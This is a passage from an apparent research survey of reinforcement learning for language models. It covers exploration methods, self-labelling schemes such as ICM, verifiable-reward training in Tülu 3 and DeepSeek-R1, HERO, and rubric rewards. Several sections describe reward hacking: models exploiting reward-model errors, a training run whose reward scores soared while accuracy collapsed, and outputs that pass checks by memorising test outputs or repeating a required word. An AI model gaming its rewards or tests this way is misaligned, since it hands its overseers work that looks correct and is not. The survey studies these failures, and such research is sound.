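| Summaries, Gemma 2B | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
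| Summaries, Gemma 7B | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 2.02 | 2.02 |
| Instructions, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Instructions, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 1.35 | 1.43 |

On summaries, the curiosity bonus recovered 37% of the variety that RLHF had removed from the smaller Gemma model, but only 8% for the larger one. Quality hardly changed, but the same reward model was used to train the models and score their answers, so its scores can't be used to detect answers that exploit its mistakes. It is more reassuring that GPT-4, as an outside judge, gave all four models higher marks with the bonus on a separate set of questions.

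The experiments do not show that curiosity saves labels. The reward model learned from a fixed set of comparisons before exploration began, and nobody labelled the new answers. Curiosity did save computing time on summaries with Gemma 2B, reaching a comparable score after 2,500 training steps instead of 4,640.

Novelty is also a less reliable guide in text than in a robot's movements. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that a model can inflate some novelty scores by writing incoherently. *ExTra* (2026) avoids this by rewarding novelty only in answers that pass an automatic correctness test.

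### Optimism about untried answers

Exploration can reduce the number of labels needed if people judge the new answers during training. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) presents XPO, a method designed for this setting. XPO builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats $\beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ as the score of answer $y$, where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model. A smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from the original.

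In each round of XPO, the current model and the original model each answer the same prompt, and a labeller picks the better answer. Training then minimises

$$\alpha\sum\log\pi(\tilde y)-\sum\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the other, and $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The second sum is ordinary DPO. The first is XPO's addition, in which $\tilde y$ is the original model's answer. It makes the original model's usual answers less likely, which leaves more probability for untried ones.

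Suppose the model gives its usual answer a probability of 0.99, whose logarithm is −0.01. Lowering the probability to 0.6 reduces the logarithm to −0.51 and the loss by $0.5\alpha$, and the model gives a different answer 40% of the time. If people dislike the other answers, the DPO term pushes the probability of those answers back down.

The XPO paper proves that learning can be very slow when answers are only sampled from the current model. In its example there are two possible answers, and the original model almost never gives the better one. DPO with new labels in every round can then remain well short of the best policy for $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds. Each round uses one label, so that is about 260 labels for $\beta=0.02$ and 134,000 for $\beta=0.01$. XPO has a guarantee that holds even if the original model rarely produces good answers.

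In a proof-of-concept experiment, XPO matched versions of DPO with passive or heuristic exploration while using significantly less preference data.

### Comparisons that teach little

Li and Yan (2025) argue in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that methods of this kind can be optimistic about the right answers but still collect labels for the wrong comparisons. They begin with VPO, a similar method that compares two answers from the current model. Their example has three possible answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0.

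In the simplest version, VPO measures uncertainty relative to A, so it favours B and C, whose rewards relative to A are unknown. It then compares B and C with each other, which reveals nothing about A. If the first comparison leaves out A, which happens four times in nine when all three are equally likely, later comparisons may leave it out too. With probability at least 16%, VPO stays at least 0.5 short of the best policy for $\tfrac12e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$ rounds, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward the model allows. With $r_{\max}=1$ and $\beta=0.05$, that is about 243 million rounds.

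XPO avoids this failure by comparing each new answer with one from the original model. But if the original model is poor, its answers lose to good ones almost every time. Suppose it nearly always gives an answer with a reward of 0, while two rare answers have rewards of 10 and 8. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the two good answers beat the poor one with probabilities of 0.99995 and 0.9997. It would take thousands of such comparisons to tell which good answer is better, whereas comparing the two directly favours the better one 88% of the time.

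Li and Yan prove that this way of sampling can also waste exponentially many comparisons, but their result is weaker because it guarantees a shortfall of only 0.01, with a probability of at least 1/64. The result doesn't contradict XPO's guarantee, because the number of labels in that guarantee can also grow exponentially with the range of the rewards.

Their alternative compares an answer from the newest model with one from the previous model, so the comparison answers improve as the models do. It measures uncertainty relative to the newest model. Wu and Sun's algorithm also compares successive policies. If the penalty for moving away from the original model is zero, the total loss over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $\sqrt T$ and no longer depends exponentially on the range of rewards.

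The proof covers a fixed list of answers to a single prompt, and the bound grows with the square of the number of answers. A language model can write far too many answers for the bound to be directly useful. But the argument about which pairs to compare doesn't depend on the size of the list, and it gives a practical reason to keep updating the answers used for comparison.

### Labels from consistency

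Some methods use no new preference labels at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label its own training data by looking for labels that fit together. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for the set of labels $D$ with the highest value of

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P\left(y_i\mid x_i,\,D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\right)-I(D)$$

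The first term measures how well the model can predict each label $y_i$ from its question $x_i$ and all the other labelled examples. The second, $I(D)$, counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both marked correct.

If the labels for four solutions to one maths problem follow correctness, the model might predict each label with a probability of 0.9, for a total log-probability of $4\ln0.9=-0.42$. Random labels that it predicts with a probability of 0.5 total −2.77. Marking every solution correct could score better than the true labels, say −0.21 at 0.95 each, because identical labels are easy to predict. The penalty for contradictions rules this out if the solutions reach different answers.

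ICM starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time, fixing contradictions as it goes. It keeps any change that raises $U$ and sometimes keeps one that lowers it, so it can escape a poor early guess. The model then trains on the finished labels.

ICM matched training on the correct labels in tests of mathematical correctness and common misconceptions. It beat training on crowdsourced human labels at judging which of two answers is more helpful and harmless. That comparison somewhat disadvantages the human labels, because one annotator labeled each training pair while the test used the majority view of four. ICM also guessed the gender of a blog's author with 80% accuracy, compared with an estimated 60% for people.

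Wen and colleagues also used a variant of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of answers, trained a reward model on them, and used that model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant's average score matched that of one trained with production-quality human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding. The scores came from another reward model, so they don't show which assistant people would have preferred.

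A model can also learn from pairs of answers made without an annotator. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) builds on a method that treats the real continuation of a web text as the better answer and a continuation from another text as the worse one. The paper extends this method to reward models for text and images, but still uses one labelled benchmark to choose which layer of the network to read.

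### Sharpening what the model already knows

Other methods reward a model directly for its own confidence, or for agreeing with the majority of its answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (2026) describes both kinds of method, including Intuitor, which uses the model's confidence as its only reward.

Suppose a model trained with a majority-vote reward initially answers "12" to a problem 60% of the time and "15" 40% of the time. Training pushes the share of "12" towards 100%. Accuracy on that problem therefore rises from 60% towards 100% if 12 is correct, but falls from 40% towards zero if 15 is correct. If nothing learned on one problem carries over to others and the majority answers stay the same, final accuracy can't exceed the share of problems where the majority answer was initially correct.

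A confidence reward carries a similar risk of collapse, because a model that is completely certain of one wrong answer can get as much reward as a model that is certain and right. The contradictions term in ICM guards against one form of this collapse, but only where the labels must obey a logical rule.

The available evidence fits the view that these methods mostly sharpen knowledge the model already has. The same survey reports that the gains depend on the model's initial entropy, or how varied its answers are before training. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that consistency-based methods work when the pretrained model already approximates the data well. ICM also did better with a stronger model. On the misconceptions test, it fell moderately short of training on correct labels with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but matched it with a 70-billion-parameter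 one.

Wen and colleagues built a test that no such method could pass. They imagined a person who likes poems about the sun, and made pairs of poems in which only the better one mentioned the sun. The model had to judge which poem was better without knowing about this taste, and ICM did no better than guessing. Even a perfectly consistent set of labels could reflect only the model's own idea of a good poem, so someone had to tell the model what this person liked.

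## 2022–2026: Checkable rewards beside preference labels in language models

A program can check whether a sum is right, whether code passes its tests, or whether an essay has the four paragraphs the user asked for. The result can serve as a checkable reward for a language model, like points in a game, so people don't have to compare those answers for correctness. Much of what people ask of a language model can't be checked this way, since only a person can say which poem they like. Laboratories therefore often train on both checkable rewards and rewards based on people's preferences, and have to decide how to combine them.

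### What InstructGPT asked of its labellers

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described InstructGPT, an early assistant from OpenAI that relied on people for all its feedback. A team of about 40 contractors did the labelling, and training had three stages:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the language model GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
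2. They ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned from the rankings.
3. PPO trained the language model on the reward model's scores, using 31,000 prompts with no labels.

A ranking of four answers implies six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine implies 36. The 33,000 rankings therefore contain between 198,000 and 1.19 million comparisons, though these are less useful than the same number of separate labels. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the comparisons together as independent examples, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data.

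Even so, GPT-3 learned little of what it could do from these labels. It was pre-trained to predict the next token in a vast amount of internet text, which contains lessons, arguments, stories and insults. A pre-trained model can produce all of these, and training on labels makes some of them more likely. Pre-training thus gives a language model a range of behaviours, as skill discovery tries to do for a robot, though the language model learns its behaviours from text that people wrote.

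Two results support this view. In 85% of comparisons, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's. That figure fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt began with a few well-chosen examples, so some of the desired behaviour was available without further training. InstructGPT could also follow instructions in languages other than English and answer questions about code, although its fine-tuning data contained very few such prompts.

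Checks depend on pre-training too, because they can reward only answers that the model produces. In *DeepSeek-R1*, a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) say that the mathematics and code in their pre-training data supplied plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select. During training, they sampled 16 answers to each question. If a model solves a problem in 15.6% of attempts, at least one of 16 answers will be right 93% of the time. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, that chance falls to 0.16%, so the check almost never has a correct answer to reward.

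### Replacing the reward model with a check

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) gave the method its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They kept the RLHF procedure, including its penalty for moving away from the original model, but replaced the reward model with a program that gives 10 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. About half of their roughly 30,000 prompts were maths problems with known answers, and the rest were instructions with a constraint that a program could test.

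People still have to write the problems, answers and tests, but a program can use one known answer to grade any number of attempts. In one of Lambert and colleagues' experiments, each answer was used to grade about 13 attempts. DeepSeek's first reasoning model, R1-Zero, trained for 10,400 steps with 512 attempts per step, so automatic checks graded about 5.3 million attempts that no person had to read.

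Tülu 3 had already learned from preferences through DPO before the checks were introduced. The table shows what the checks added.

| Benchmark | 8B model, before | 8B model, after | 70B model, before | 70B model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 84.3 | 87.6 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 42.0 | 43.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| Testable instructions (IFEval) | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
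| Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 33.5 | 34.5 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
| Safety | 87.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| Average of all benchmarks | 64.4 | 64.8 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

The gains are small and mostly in the skills that the checks covered. The largest version, with 405 billion parameters, gained more on competition maths, rising from 59.9 to 67.3.

Lambert and colleagues also tried adding the reward model's preference score to the check. This did worse than the check alone on school maths and made average performance across all benchmarks noisier. They concluded that the preference score was best left out, but they had tested only the simplest way of combining the two.

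### Four answers, two of them correct

Suppose a model writes four answers to a maths problem. A and B pass the check, and C and D fail. The reward model gives preference scores of 0.3 to the terse answer A, 0.7 to the clear answer B, 0.9 to the well-written but wrong answer C, and 0.1 to the muddled answer D. The table shows the reward for each answer under different schemes.

| Reward | A (passes) | B (passes) | C (fails) | D (fails) |
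|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Preference score only | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Weighted sum, half check | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Weighted sum, one-tenth check | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Preference score only if the answer passes | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Preference score ranks answers within each group | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

A laboratory can also use different rewards for different prompts. It would then score answers to this problem with the check alone and poems with the preference score alone.

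With equal weights, the weighted sum ranks both correct answers first. When the check has a weight of only one tenth, the polished wrong answer ranks first. Using the check as a gate, as in the fifth row, prevents this but gives answer A little credit for being correct. The method in the last row keeps the correct answers well ahead and uses the preference score only to separate answers with the same check result.

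How much each answer affects training depends on the other answers. Many reasoning models train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and converts their rewards into advantages:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Under the gate, A's advantage is 0.17 and B's is 1.57. With the check alone, both are 1. But if all four answers pass or all four fail, the check gives them equal rewards and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

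### Different prompts for each reward

Guo and colleagues trained R1-Zero with no preference labels. It started from a pre-trained model and received rewards only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But it mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was weak at writing and general questions.

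DeepSeek-R1 was an attempt to fix these problems. Its training alternated between imitation and reinforcement learning, and used preference scores only at the end. In the table, AlpacaEval and ArenaHard use a language model to judge answers to open-ended prompts. R1-Zero is a separate model rather than the first stage of R1.

| Model | Latest training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
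| R1-Zero | Checks | 77.9 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| R1, stage 1 | Imitating thousands of examples | 59.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| R1, stage 2 | Checks | 74.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| R1, stage 3 | Imitating reasoning and general answers | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| R1, final | Checks and preference scores | 79.8 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

In stage 2, training on checks raised the maths score by 15 points but had mixed effects on the open-ended benchmarks. The final stage used checks for maths, coding and logic prompts, and scores from reward models for helpfulness or safety for general prompts. It brought large gains on open-ended prompts and a small gain in maths.

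Guo and colleagues report no version of the final stage without preference scores, so their results don't isolate the effect of those scores. The ArenaHard gain may also partly reflect R1 learning what that benchmark's style of judging rewards, because the helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs that another language model, DeepSeek-V3, had judged using ArenaHard's prompt format.

Preference scores were also less reliable than checkable rewards. Guo and colleagues used preference scores in only the last 400 of 1,700 training steps because they found that training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking. They avoided learned rewards on reasoning tasks for the same reason.

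### Ranking the answers that a check can't separate

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, tested a better way to use both rewards on the same prompt. They first measured each reward's errors on 750 answers to maths problems that are hard to check. The best rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers but rejected about a third of the correct ones, often because of their format. A reward model with a low threshold accepted 92% of the correct answers but also 46% of the wrong ones.

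Their method, HERO, produces the last row of the four-answer table. Within the passing group and the failing group separately, it rescales the preference scores to a number $u$ between 0 for the lowest and 1 for the highest. The reward is then

$$\hat r=1-\beta+2\beta u\ \text{ if the answer passes},\qquad \hat r=-\alpha+2\alpha u\ \text{ if it fails}$$

With $\alpha=\beta=0.05$, passing answers get rewards between 0.95 and 1.05, and failing ones between −0.05 and 0.05. HERO also gives more weight to prompts whose answers vary widely in preference score.

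The next table compares the accuracy, in per cent, of a model with 4 billion parameters after training on 2,000 easy-to-check problems, 2,000 hard-to-check problems, or 1,000 of each. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 48.2 on the easy-to-check test problems and 47.1 on the hard-to-check ones.

| Training problems | Test problems | Check only | Reward model only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
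| Easy to check | Easy to check | 58.3 | 56.4 | 62.0 |
| Easy to check | Hard to check | 57.1 | 54.6 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Easy to check | 47.4 | 55.1 | 56.8 |
| Hard to check | Hard to check | 54.2 | 53.7 | 56.5 |
| Mixed | Easy to check | 56.1 | 55.1 | 58.8 |
| Mixed | Hard to check | 58.9 | 54.0 | 64.1 |

HERO was ahead in all six comparisons. On a second model, it led by two to six points in the same six comparisons. The checker was least useful when the training problems were hard to check, because it gave no reward for many correct answers. Tao and colleagues chose those problems by finding generated solutions that failed the checker, so some may have been hard to solve rather than hard to check.

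How the rewards were combined mattered more than having both. On one set of hard-to-check problems, weighted sums scored between 60.2 and 61.4, about the same as the check alone (61.0), while HERO scored 73.2. HERO still scored 69.4 without its extra weighting of prompts, so most of the gain came from ranking answers within groups. This helps to explain why adding the two rewards together had disappointed Lambert and colleagues.

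Ranking the failed answers contributed more than ranking the correct ones, possibly because some of the "failures" were correct answers that the checker had rejected. The small $\alpha$ limits the preference score's influence less than it seems to, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If all four answers in the earlier example fail, HERO gives them rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, which the division turns into advantages between −1.26 and 1.26. The polished wrong answer C then gets a larger advantage than a correct answer got from the check alone.

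Relying only on the reward model was much riskier. In one run on hard-to-check problems, the average reward-model score rose from below 5 to over 30 in the first 100 steps. Accuracy on a standard maths benchmark fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and almost to zero by step 150. The reward-model scores in the table presumably come from before any collapse like this.

### Better performance is not the same as fewer labels

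None of these experiments measures how many human labels a check saves. Lambert and colleagues added checks after their models had finished preference training. Guo and colleagues took their helpfulness comparisons from a language model, so an AI judge, not a check, replaced any human comparisons they avoided. Tao and colleagues used the same trained reward model throughout. It had learned mainly from problems with checkable answers, so HERO's results provide little evidence about human taste.

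Lambert and colleagues came closest when they used checkable rewards to train an earlier version of their model, from before preference training. It reached the same reward on the training problems but moved further from its starting point, and starting from the stronger, preference-trained model usually gave better test results. Preference training therefore seems to help even on checkable tasks, but they didn't vary the amount of preference data.

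Ranking the four answers in the example settles six pairs. The check already settles the four pairs that contain one correct and one incorrect answer, so a person would have to compare only A with B and C with D. If all four answers pass or all fail, the check settles none of the pairs.

The number of labels saved across all of a model's uses also depends on what people ask for. Classification and question answering, which are easy to score automatically, made up about 18% of InstructGPT's prompts, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. If labels were spread evenly over those prompts, perfect automatic checks for classification and question answering would have saved less than a fifth of the labels. The share saved is probably larger for a model that mainly writes code. As with PEBBLE's exploration phase, measuring the saving would require training runs with several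 different numbers of labels.

### What a check leaves out

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) the dominant approach for reasoning models and agents. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible, because a program gives the same result every time and costs almost nothing to run, while a reward model is an approximation whose errors the policy can exploit.

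A policy can also exploit a check. A program that stores the expected output for each tested input will pass its tests but fail on other inputs. Similarly, a model told to mention a river five times could write "river" five times in a row. Lambert and colleagues found examples of such over-optimisation on their prompts with constraints. They also found that average performance usually fell as training moved a model further from its starting point.

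Other problems arise because the check leaves out a quality that people care about. R1-Zero's mixing of languages did not reduce its reward, since the check covered only the final answer and the format. Guo and colleagues later added a reward for the share of words in the right language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance. Such additions are proxies, like the hand-written rewards for robots, and may also need correcting.

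*Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses human demonstrations to teach qualities that tests miss. A model that learns to fix bugs by imitation writes small patches that look like a programmer's work but don't reliably fix the bug. Training on tests alone makes the patches correct but doesn't reward the model for writing them as people would. The paper's method, VARL, trains a second network to distinguish the model's answers from human ones, and rewards the model for answers that pass the check and resemble human work. This requires no human comparisons, but it does require good human demonstrations of the task.

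Much open-ended work lacks even a partial check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. In their first tests of whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. One would expect this if training mainly improves performance on tasks that a program can reward, but the tests didn't compare training methods, and long research projects are difficult for other reasons too.

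### Turning a judgement into a list of checks

One response is to break an open-ended judgement into smaller questions. A rubric lists criteria for a good answer, each with a weight, and a language model usually judges whether the answer meets them. In the version that *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) describes, the reward is

$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_jv_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0}w_j}$$

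where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, negative for faults, and $v_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Suppose somebody asks about chest pain. A rubric might give 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for explaining why and 1 for brevity, and take off 2 for suggesting a drug without asking about allergies. A long answer that gives the advice and the explanation but also suggests a drug earns (5 + 3 − 2)/9, or 0.67. A rubric with a single yes-or-no criterion for correctness is an ordinary checkable reward.

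Rubrics remove the need for comparisons but require other work. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model writes each rubric using a reference answer as a guide, so a person or a model must first supply a good answer. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) uses only the prompt to generate a rubric and code that checks any testable constraints, so it needs no reference answers or preference labels. That could save many human labels, but the rubric can contain only what the prompt reveals. It would miss the unstated taste for poems about the sun that Wen and colleagues used to make their own method fail.

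The judge can also be wrong. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues mainly that training tolerates erroneous rewards, but it also notes that rubric rewards depend strongly on the verifier's quality. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains its judge on the median score from several leading models, which removes one model's occasional mistakes but keeps any bias that most of them share. Unlike the confidence rewards of the previous section, though, a rubric is written down, so a person can read it and object to what it rewards.

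Rubrics seem to work best alongside checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which combining checks for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended questions worked better than using either alone. For research reports, *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) gives the rubric a weight of 0.5, format and citations 0.2 each, and use of search 0.1.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) relies much more heavily on its judge. It trains a language model to predict what an agent will observe after each action. A judge gives each prediction 5 to 25 points on a rubric, and if a program can check the prediction, it gives 0 or 25. The rubric counts for 90% of the reward and the program for 10%, so a correct prediction with 20 rubric points earns 20.5, while a wrong one with 24 earns 21.6. *Qwen-AgentWorld* describes the check as an anchor against reward hacking, but with these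 weights the check can change which of two predictions earns more only when their rubric scores are less than 2.8 points apart.
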